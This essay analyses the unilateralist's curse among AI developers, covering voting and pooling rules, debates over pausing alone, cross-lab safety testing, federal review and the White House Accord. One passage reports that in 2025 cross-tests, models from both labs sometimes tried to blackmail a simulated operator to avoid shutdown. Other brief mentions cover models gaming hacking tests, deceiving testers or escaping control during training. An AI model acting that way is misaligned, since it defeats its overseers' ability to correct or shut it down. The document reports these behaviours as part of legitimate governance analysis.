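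AI developers have few customs of this kind. A company can obey SB 53 in full and still release a model based on its own optimistic estimate, because the law only requires it to report the risks. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai each gave selected partners early access to models with strong hacking skills, which could become a custom. But each company decided for itself how long to wait, and Z.ai waited two weeks. Bostrom and colleagues also warn that existing institutions may be biased, in which case deferring to them spreads the bias.

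Another rule is to let one actor decide. In Bostrom and colleagues' example, the tallest person able to take the step does so if they think it worthwhile, and nobody else acts. Height has nothing to do with judgment, but the group now acts on one estimate, which is as likely to be too low as too high, instead of the highest of many. In the worked example with five actors, the chance of taking a step worth −1 falls from 58% to 16%. But nobody corrects the tallest person's mistakes. If that person overrates steps by half a unit on average, the chance rises to 31%.

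Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people would accept such a rule. Among AI developers, the obvious choice to decide for everyone is the company that reaches a capability first, since it has had the most time to study it. Anthropic would then have decided whether anyone should publish the weights of a model like Mythos Preview. Z.ai would hardly have agreed to that, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and benefits when nobody gives similar ones away.

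A developer can also imagine a vote, and take the step only if it thinks a majority of those able to take it would approve. This requires no communication, but the developer must know something about what its rivals think. Suppose good and bad steps are equally common and a developer has only its own estimate. If that estimate is positive, the step is probably good, so the developer should expect most of its rivals to have positive estimates too. It will then act just as it would have under the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that the rule of imagining a vote helps only if the most optimistic actors realise that they are unusually optimistic.

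Partial knowledge of the majority's verdict helps somewhat. If each of the five developers independently has a 90% chance of guessing that verdict correctly, someone takes the step worth −1 in 43% of cases. The curse persists because it takes only one developer that overestimates support for the step. A developer that followed the rule strictly would also take a step it thought harmful if it expected the others to approve. Requiring each developer to favour the step itself as well lowers the chance that someone takes it to 10%.

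| Rule for five developers | Chance of taking a step worth −1 | Chance of missing a step worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive rule | 58% | Almost zero |
| Act if you expect a majority to approve | 43% | 2% |
| One designated developer decides | 16% | 16% |
| Act if you favour the step and expect a majority to approve | 10% | 3% |
| Act if your estimate is above 1.13 | 8% | 5% |
| Hold a real majority vote | 3% | 3% |

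The fourth row is probably too favourable. It assumes that a developer's mistake about the step is unrelated to its mistake about its rivals, but people tend to overestimate how many others share their views.

### Whose opinion counts?

Bostrom and colleagues mostly count only the actors able to take the step, because those actors are often easy to identify, but they leave open whether this is right. In one of their examples, two of the three actors who could take a step think it would be for the best, while almost all the millions of people it would affect think it would do harm. Imagining a vote that includes those millions seems morally better.

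Another reason to look beyond developers is that AI companies attract optimists, and a majority of optimists can easily be wrong. If all five developers overrate steps by half a unit on average, a majority wrongly favours the step worth −1 about 17% of the time, compared with 3% if they are unbiased. Outside experts would improve the verdict as long as they didn't share the bias. Members of the public usually know less about the technology, but they can help decide how much risk they should bear for a given benefit, which isn't a technical question.

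Bostrom and colleagues also consider excluding a party from a group's vote. In their example, five nations can each cool the planet, and four promise to follow a majority vote. The fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. Counting its vote seems unfair to the other four, who are giving up some of their freedom to decide, and excluding it would give nations a reason to make the promise. But the fifth nation's scientists may be as good as anyone's. A developer could therefore deny a vote to a rival that won't promise to follow the result, and still learn from that rival's evidence.

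### What about Daniel Ellsberg?

The principle would have ruled out some actions that many people now admire. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most others with access to them presumably thought a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had imagined a vote among those people and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and concede that much of what we now call progress came from people who defied their contemporaries.

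They reply that we may remember defiance more readily when it worked out well. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote, since many outsiders might have wanted him to publish. The second reply makes the principle too easy to get around, because someone who chooses the voters after making up their mind can usually find a group that agrees. Z.ai could have included open-source programmers among the voters, for example, and Anthropic could have included security officials. A developer would have to settle whose opinions count before it evaluates the step.

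Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues more convincingly that Ellsberg's colleagues were not impartial judges of the common good. Many of them had taken part in the conduct that the Pentagon Papers exposed, so their silence was poor evidence that a leak would be harmful. Likewise, if an employee finds that an AI company is hiding a danger, the executives' wish to keep it quiet should count for little.

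*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects more broadly that a principle of conformity would add one more obstacle to progress, because people already conform by reflex, stay loyal to their group and punish dissenters with anything from lost promotions to execution. Its examples of people who did good by acting alone include Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis; Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery; Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands; and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who treated a warning of American missiles as a false alarm.

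Schindler, Tubman, Semmelweis and Petrov were in different positions from a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights. Schindler and Tubman were resisting people whose values they rejected. Hospitals could have stopped the handwashing Semmelweis introduced if it hadn't worked. Petrov's decision made an irreversible disaster less likely.

Bostrom and colleagues accept part of the objection. Past scholars may have been so deferential that the curse did some good by counteracting their conformity. The principle should therefore be decisive only where the curse is stronger than the pressure to conform. They suspect the curse is now stronger in science, which rewards originality and being first. This seems even more likely in AI development, where a company can gain customers and investors by launching a model early.

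The post does make an exception for fields such as weapons technology, but says that people there already understand the harms and that altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a counterexample. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively. The harms of AI are also far from widely understood, since thoughtful people's estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold.

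### Institutions usually catch bad ideas

Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but thinks society usually keeps it under control. Many cities could probably afford to cool the planet with sulfates, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over the rest of the world's objections. Long international negotiations would come first. Individuals don't have to reason perfectly if the institutions around them catch most of their mistakes.

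Armstrong makes exceptions for extreme but unlikely disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies. When critics challenged experiments that could have let dangerous flu viruses escape, researchers pointed to internal reviews and reviews by colleagues with similar priorities. Those checks were meant for ordinary research, and nobody had reason to think they worked for a small chance of a catastrophe. Governments in the 1920s were poorly equipped to detect or regulate pollution from leaded petrol. Armstrong argues that its designer should have taken much more care because nobody else would catch a mistake.

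In 2016, Armstrong wrote that future AI fell under all of these exceptions, though the AI of the time did not. Regulation has since improved in some areas. The American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its launch, so a developer releasing a hosted model in the United States has some reason to expect that someone will correct a bad mistake. It has much less reason to expect this when it tests a model internally or publishes weights.

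### What if only one developer defers?

In the pure model, a developer's restraint makes a difference only if nobody else wants to take the step. Suppose a step's true value is −1, and a developer estimates that it is positive but holds back, while its four rivals follow the naive rule. There is a 50% chance that none of the four favours the step, so that the developer's restraint prevents it. With nine rivals the chance is 21%, and with nineteen it is 4%. One careful developer can therefore do a lot of good when few others can take the step, as with the largest training runs, but very little when many can. For example, Connor Leahy withheld his copy of GPT-2, but two graduates published theirs about ten weeks after he announced his decision.

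Restraint can achieve more if it changes what other developers do. Rivals may take it as evidence of danger, particularly if the developer explains what it found, but they can respond only if they hear about it in time. On 30 November, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Dario Amodei had disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic.

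A developer can also set an example. On 12 September, Sam Altman backed Dario Amodei's call to slow down and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment about evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). By the end of that day, Berkowitz reported, the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace. This is good evidence that one company's promise can help draw promises from others. It is weaker evidence about stopping, which is a much greater sacrifice, and the companies were all under the same public pressure at the time.

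Conditional promises can reduce the risk of going first. A company that promises to stop only if its rivals do isn't exposed in the meantime to the competitive pressure that 1,386 employees of frontier companies described in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge for individual researchers instead of companies. If such a pledge took effect only once 500 people had signed, the first hundred wouldn't be risking their jobs for nothing. But people who expect the pledge never to take effect can also sign it, so a signature is only modest evidence that someone would stop.

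### The dispute over stopping alone

In autumn 2026, several writers argued about whether a worried developer should stop even if no rival has promised to follow. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) named this strategy SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", and argued that it would do more harm than good.

Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. If that fails, he would fall back on Plan C, in which the companies most serious about alignment stay ahead of the rest. Just before superintelligence, they would pause together for as long as their lead lasted and use the time for alignment research, with help from very advanced AI. If one of these companies has a six-month lead and stops now while its competitors continue, it will use up that lead while its models are still too weak to help much with the research, and it will have none left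 just before superintelligence, when the lead matters most.

Decker (2026) agrees in *Three Points About AI Safety*. Careful monitoring and delays are expensive, and Decker thinks companies can afford them only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker promises that the views in it are independent.

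Some simple arithmetic shows what the dispute depends on. Let a be the chance of a worldwide pause if the developer carries on. Let G be the chance that things go well with such a pause, L the chance without one if the developer still has its lead, and U the chance without one if it has used the lead up. Stopping alone is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a worldwide pause by more than

(1 − a) × (L − U) / (G − U).

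If a is 20%, G is 90%, L is 50% and U is 30%, stopping is the better choice only if it raises the chance of a worldwide pause by at least 27 percentage points. Few people would expect one company to have that much effect. But if L is only 35%, because a lead doesn't help much, 7 points are enough. It isn't surprising that the two sides disagree, since nobody has measured how much a lead is worth or how much one company's decision would influence the others.

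The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company stops its frontier training runs, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the others don't follow. The company can define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much easier than finding a definition that suits a whole industry. In the example, a pause that used up a third of the lead and of its 20-point benefit would have to raise the chance of a worldwide pause by 11 points instead of 27. Any alignment research done during the pause would lower that figure further.

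Irving argues that getting companies to promise to stop if others do is no easier than getting them to pause first, because a company would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies don't usually do. A company that pauses first doesn't need this evidence to begin, but it must later judge whether the others have followed, and a rival could announce a pause while still training in private. Irving's plan therefore works best if outsiders can check who is training.

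*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) recommends the same order of events for the contest with China. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China serious intent, then try to negotiate. Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible, only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also replies to Alexander's claim that stopping damages the fallback, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. He agrees that many of the good outcomes may come through Plan C, and that an extreme version of SURA could make it less likely to work. But he expects, though he isn't certain, that reasonable versions would help even there, partly because a leader who advances AI leaves everyone with less time. How much time a leader would save by stopping depends on how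 closely the others follow it. A developer that trains its models on answers from the leader's models would slow down, while one with its own methods and plenty of chips might not.

Mowshowitz also thinks that people who quit the major labs and raise the alarm have an effect. In September, the four labs endorsed a slower pace within two weeks of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which fits this view. But the summer's break-ins had already given the public reason to worry, so it is hard to say how much his resignation added.

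In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on different grounds. He thinks it amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should hurry. Any developer can say that about itself, and if they all do, they all accelerate. This is another case of benevolent preemption, where the developers that most overrate themselves have the strongest reason to go first. Buterin judges a way of behaving by what would happen if everyone adopted it, and the principle of conformity does well by that standard. But the principle can still be a bad rule for a developer whose rivals ignore it.

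Alexander answered that he wants a mutual pause too, and objects only to giving up when bargaining has failed. In a passage that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander compares stopping alone to a country scrapping its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace replies with an imaginary world in which firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone. One country secretly builds an arsenal to seize power, and another races to build its own first, promising to use it against the first country. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the second country.

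The two comparisons differ on whether the careful side's project protects people or endangers them. Nuclear weapons can deter an enemy without anyone firing them. A superintelligent AI might escape its developer's control during training, even if the developer means well. Stopping would give up some protection if the careful developer could control what it builds, but otherwise it would remove one source of danger, even if other developers carried on.

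Alexander's argument doesn't support publishing weights. A developer that doesn't publish its weights keeps its lead and can still use the model for alignment research, so it can defer to its peers on whether to publish without weakening Plan C.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He added that he thinks AI can be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic would thus stop when its own estimate changed. A developer that followed the principle of conformity might have to stop sooner, once enough of its peers had concluded that AI could not be built safely, even if it still disagreed.

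## Could developers evaluate and decide together?

Developers could evaluate and decide together, and the arithmetic suggests that deciding together would prevent most of the mistakes the curse causes. By late 2026, developers had shared some test results and made several safety promises alongside one another, but each still decided alone whether to take a risky step.

In the worked example, five developers estimate the value of a step with independent, standard normal errors. The table shows how often they would take a step worth −1, and how often they would pass up a step worth +1, under different rules.

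| Rule | Chance of taking the harmful step | Chance of missing the good step |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 58% | 0.01% |
| Two approvals | 18% | 0.3% |
| Three approvals (a majority) | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Four approvals | 0.3% | 18% |
| All five must approve | 0.01% | 58% |
| Pool the evidence and act if the average estimate is positive | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Requiring everyone's approval gives each developer a veto. The group then almost never takes a harmful step, but it also rejects more than half of the good ones.

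A veto can still make sense if wrongly taking a step is much worse than wrongly missing one. If good and harmful steps are equally common, a majority vote is the best of the five voting rules as long as neither mistake is more than 5.3 times as bad as the other. If wrongly taking a step is worse than that, requiring four approvals is better. Unanimity becomes the best rule only when wrongly taking a step is about 150 times as bad as wrongly missing one.

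Irreversible steps raise this ratio. A developer can't recall published weights, but a group that wrongly refuses to publish can change its mind next year. If a year's delay loses a tenth of a good step's value, a wrong refusal loses 0.1 and a wrong approval loses 1. The ratio is 10, so the group should require four approvals. If the developer can withdraw a release, a wrong approval also loses less, and a simple majority may be enough.

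Repeated votes increase the risk that a group takes a harmful, irreversible step, because the step has to be approved only once. If the group held ten majority votes, each with fresh, independent evidence, it would have a 27% chance of approving the step at least once. Requiring four approvals in each vote lowers that to 2.7%.

Pooling works better than voting because a vote ignores how strong each developer's evidence is. The vote of a developer with alarming test results counts the same as the vote of one with mild doubts. A cautious group that pools its evidence can also raise the threshold for acting. If it acts only when the average estimate is above 0.5, it takes the harmful step 0.04% of the time and misses the good one 13% of the time. Both rates are lower than under the four-approval rule.

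An average of the developers' estimates of a release's value is easy to manipulate. If four developers report −1 and the fifth claims +5, the average is +0.2 and the group goes ahead. In a vote, the fifth developer would have lost four to one. Developers would therefore need to share evidence that others can check, such as test results and access to the model, and not just their conclusions.

Sharing information can also be dangerous. Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most want to keep it secret, but one mentions it at a conference. A developer with a possibly dangerous training method could avoid this problem by showing it to a trusted evaluator, who tells the other developers only whether it is dangerous.

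An outside evaluator would also help catch errors the developers share. If the five developers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, pooling lowers the chance of taking the harmful step only to about 10%. Adding one evaluator who is no more accurate than a developer, but whose errors are independent of theirs, lowers it to about 5%.

### Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic came close to this kind of outside check in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They relaxed some of the usual safeguards for the tests and published their findings on 27 August.

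Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, mostly in long simulated conversations that gave them chances to misbehave. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Anthropic's models to help with simulated misuse, including requests about biological weapons. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, behaved as well as Claude or better in most of the tests. When given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive, every model from both companies at least sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down.

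OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that they were good at putting their developer's instructions above a user's, but that some jailbreaks worked better on them than on o3. In a test of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and made more errors.

The exercise was somewhat surprising, because having labs scrutinise each other was one of the least popular ideas in a 2023 survey of 51 experts cited in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing*. It scored 0.7 on average, on a scale from −2 to 2. The exercise was worthwhile because each company looked for problems with methods the other hadn't designed. But it came too late to affect any release decision, since all the models were already public, and neither company had promised to act on the results.

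The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares information more regularly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025, its members agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI. Each member decides for itself how to respond to a warning.

Government institutes can compare rival developers' models without the developers sharing anything with each other. In late 2024, the British AI Security Institute and the American body now called CAISI tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. The institutes gave the developers detailed results and published summaries. Neither institute can stop a release. For open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, the testers published their findings after the weights were already out and could not be recalled.

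### A federal review in secret

In June 2026, the White House set up a more formal review through Executive Order 14409. The order requires officials to develop classified tests of models' hacking skills. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and help choose those partners.

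The order allows officials to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate". This could do a lot to counter the curse. If three developers had tested a capability and decided to hold it back, officials who had seen all three models could warn a fourth developer that would otherwise not have known about those decisions. But officials don't have to share what they find, and developers don't have to take part or change their plans because of it. The tests also cover only hacking, so the review wouldn't check whether a model could help to make a biological weapon.

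Outsiders know little about how the review works. Goryachev, writing on a personal website, lists Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as participants and dates the final framework to early August. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The hacking tests are kept secret with good reason, since a developer could train its model to do well or badly on them. The case for hiding who takes part and what happens when a model worries the testers seems weaker.

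### What a joint decision needs

Evaluation gives developers better estimates, but they also need a way to act on those estimates together. An agreement to act together has to include the developer most inclined to go ahead. It also needs a rule for deciding, a way to check that members comply, and a penalty for those that don't.

Leaving one developer out of the agreement can undo its benefit. Suppose four of the five agree to act only if three of the four approve, and the fifth stays free to act alone. If the fifth is no more optimistic than the others, someone takes the step worth −1 in 17% of cases, compared with 3.1% when all five vote. But if developers can leave whenever they dislike a decision, the developer that most favours the step will be the one outside. The chance that someone takes the step is then 58%, the same as with no agreement.

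Penalties matter for the same reason. A developer that loses a vote may still be sure it is right. Suppose developers that lose go ahead anyway whenever their own estimate exceeds the penalty. A penalty of 1, equal to the harm, lowers the chance of the harmful step from 58% to 13%, and a penalty of 2 lowers it to below 4%. Unlike a general fine for risky steps, a penalty for defying the vote doesn't deter anything the group has approved.

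### Biologists stopped together in 1974

In 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Colleagues objected, and he postponed the experiment. By 1974, new methods had made it much easier to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would put DNA from animal viruses into them.

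As far as anyone knows, researchers who worked in the open complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and voted to replace the moratorium with safety rules. Riskier experiments would require better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines that its grant holders had to follow.

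The moratorium met most of the four needs, though partly by luck. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and most of their leaders knew one another. Nobody inspected the laboratories, but a biologist gains little from an experiment that can't be published, so cheating in secret was mostly pointless. Researchers could vote at the conference. Those who didn't comply risked their reputations and, from 1976, their grants.

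AI developers are in a much worse position. A company can profit from a secret training run without publishing its methods. There was also almost no genetic engineering industry at the time (Genentech opened in 1976), while AI companies have investors waiting for a return on hundreds of billions of dollars.

Even the biologists' agreement didn't cover everyone. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while their government was building a secret biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. The moratorium could not have restrained that programme, whose leaders had different aims and no interest in publishing.

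The hazards turned out to be smaller than many had feared, and the NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. The moratorium was still reasonable, because it guarded against an error that might have been irreversible, delayed research by only about seven months, and left the scientists free to resume whenever they chose.

### A plan for pausing AI development

Alaga and Schuett, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, designed a similar arrangement for frontier developers, with a specific trigger:

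1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same.
4. The developer contains the model, works out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Everyone resumes only when the safeguards meet an agreed standard.

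Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't do that once a model's weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models.

They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides when they resume |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | The public and whistleblowers | Each developer |
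| Pausing agreement | The other developers | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor that all of them hire | The auditor |
| Required pausing | A regulator | The regulator |

The voluntary version brings the curse back at the end of the pause. Each developer decides for itself when it is safe to restart, so the most optimistic one restarts first and the others have a reason to follow. Alaga and Schuett expect developers whose own models passed to be especially impatient, and would prefer any of the other versions.

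All four versions can also have the opposite problem, because one failed test stops everyone and so the most alarming result decides. If developers test ten harmless models a year and each has a 3% chance of failing by mistake, there is a 26% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Alaga and Schuett therefore want a very high threshold for failure, but they don't say where to set it, which is probably the hardest part of the plan. False alarms become a bigger problem if each developer hires a different auditor. A company that has fallen behind might even welcome a failed test, because a pause would help it catch up.

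Alaga and Schuett find the mutual auditor especially promising. A single auditor would apply the same tests to every developer and could check compliance because it would have access to their models. It would also have great power over companies that could lose billions of dollars in a pause. Those companies might agree to the arrangement only if their main competitors did too. Under a contract between developers, a company that expects to earn more than the penalty can also just pay it and carry on.

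### What the petition asked for

No developers had adopted such a scheme by the summer of 2026, but some had started asking for one. In June, Anthropic called for a way for developers to slow down together, citing its research on AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI took a similar position in July. It thought AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and it offered to help the US government develop ways to do that.

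On 28 July, employees of frontier companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They added that society may need more time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

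The statement doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet, or specify what would justify a slowdown, who would decide, or what would happen to a company that refused. This made it easier to sign, because employees who disagreed about whether to slow down now could still agree that the option should exist. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this wording masterful. Nate Soares, whom he quotes, thinks it plays down the danger, and compares the signers to engineers who think a bridge might collapse but begin by promising better commutes.

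The copy of *Pacing the Frontier* saved on the first day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company. According to figures that Mowshowitz reproduces, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These percentages are rough, since the staff numbers come from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate, and the signatories include Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

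SpaceXAI was missing, which matters more than the total because a slowdown fails if the developer keenest to proceed stays out. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Elon Musk agreed in September with Amodei's call for a slower pace, but agreeing on social media is a much weaker commitment than signing a contract.

The petition also had more corporate help than a typical staff protest. Axios reported that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. This makes it weaker evidence of what employees would demand against their employers' wishes, but the companies are more likely to accept the kind of system it describes.

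### The White House Accord kept the auditors and dropped the brakes

In his September essay, Amodei asked for slower progress, independent auditors and global cooperation. Seventeen days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes the auditors but no commitment to slow down. "Super intelligence" here means AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

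*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator should check them again. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

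The Accord originally had no deadlines. In December, the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
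| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping its promises |

A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) notes that the government announced no means of enforcement. The task force has been firmer about accidents. In October, it told the companies to report them and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

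The Accord could still reduce the curse without any joint decision, because good audits would make each company's estimates more accurate. But the auditors will check whether a company's controls work, which is only part of deciding whether to train or release a model.

The companies also choose and pay their auditors. Suppose a company could consult three equally good auditors and keep the most favourable opinion. A single auditor would approve a step worth −1 in 16% of cases, but at least one of the three would approve it in 40%. The curse would then arise within a single company. The obvious remedy is for someone else to assign the auditor, or for companies to publish every opinion they get.

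People in the auditing business have asked for rules too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both pieces come from people whose firms do this work and stand to gain from rules that favour established auditors, but the incentive they describe is real.

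Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg both called the Accord a start. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, self-policing and projecting optimism. The Accord also mentions possible future laws, which some politicians want sooner. In *STATEMENT*, Gottheimer (2026), a Democratic congressman who backs the employees' petition, called for mandatory rules after the summer's break-ins.

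The next table compares the arrangements on the four needs.

| Arrangement | Does it cover the keenest developer? | Verification | Decision rule | Penalty for defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Yes in open research; no for secret Soviet work | Informal, through publication | A vote at Asilomar | Reputation, and later grants |
| Coordinated pausing with a mutual auditor | Only if that developer joins | The auditor has access to the models | One failed test stops everyone; the auditor restarts them | Whatever the contracts provide |
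| Review under Executive Order 14409 | Only if that developer volunteers | Secret government tests of hacking skills | None | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | No company is bound | Asks governments to develop it | Leaves it open | None |
| White House Accord | Six American companies, no Chinese ones | Auditors the companies choose | Each company decides | None announced |

The Accord covers the leading American developers, including the company that was missing from the petition. The obvious next step would be to give all six companies the same auditor, or at least have their auditors use the same tests and compare results. That would move the Accord towards Alaga and Schuett's third version without a new law, though the companies would still need to agree on what happens when a model fails a test.

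### Wouldn't this be a cartel?

Competition law in the United States and the EU generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. A joint pause could look like such an agreement, because the companies would keep earning money from their existing models while saving the cost of training new ones. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who supports a slowdown and signed the petition, listed antitrust among the difficulties.

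The antitrust risk depends on what developers agree about. Telling each other that a type of model tends to deceive its testers does little harm to competition, but agreeing on launch dates or prices could do a lot. Alaga and Schuett suggest that each developer sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as an auditor or the Frontier Model Forum, so that rivals don't contract with one another. They imagine this would avoid the legal problem, but they aren't antitrust lawyers, and a court might still treat the arrangement as an agreement among rivals because its whole purpose is to make them stop together.

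Companies could get more certainty by asking the US Justice Department, which can tell them in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan. Lawmakers have also granted exemptions in other industries. A general promise to go slower would be much harder to defend than a pause that starts only after a failed safety test, ends when an outsider is satisfied and leaves prices alone. The petition largely avoids the issue by asking governments to build the system.

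### Would the biggest companies write the rules for themselves?

Developers might be able to evaluate and decide together, but the rules they agree on could favor the companies that write them. The Accord's six signatories will meet to set standards that smaller developers, who aren't among them, may later have to follow. An audit that costs $5 million is trivial for Google but could put a start-up out of business. Rules can also define danger in a way that suits the people who wrote them, since a company that sells closed models will find it easy to believe that open weights are the main problem.

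In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, rejects the charge of ulterior motives and writes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere. That is probably true, but it answers only part of the objection, because sincere people can also write rules that favour their employers.

Limiting the rules to frontier models is a better answer. Alaga and Schuett would exempt the vast majority of models, including open ones, so the rules would burden a start-up only once it could train a model comparable to the leaders'. Publishing the tests' general criteria would help outsiders notice any bias. Putting people who don't work for a developer on the deciding body would also help, by diluting the incumbents' interests and the optimism that AI companies tend to select for.

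### What about everyone outside the room?

No Chinese developer signed the Accord. If only American developers agreed to withhold a dangerous ability, the agreement might last only until a developer elsewhere achieved the same ability, perhaps a few months later. American companies could also lose customers and influence while they waited.

A few months can still be useful if defenders spend them fixing software. Expanding a small agreement may also be easier than negotiating a global one. Dean Ball, who signed the petition after joining OpenAI, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start. But an agreement between two governments would need better verification than one between companies in the same country, because neither government could send its police into the other country to check.

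Most countries have no frontier developer, so their people would share the risk without having a vote. They are no better off now, when a single foreign company can decide for them. If five developers vote honestly and are trying to serve the common good, they will make fewer mistakes about it than the most optimistic one acting alone. But if all five would gain from a step that mainly harms people abroad, a vote would approve it more reliably than the current arrangement does.
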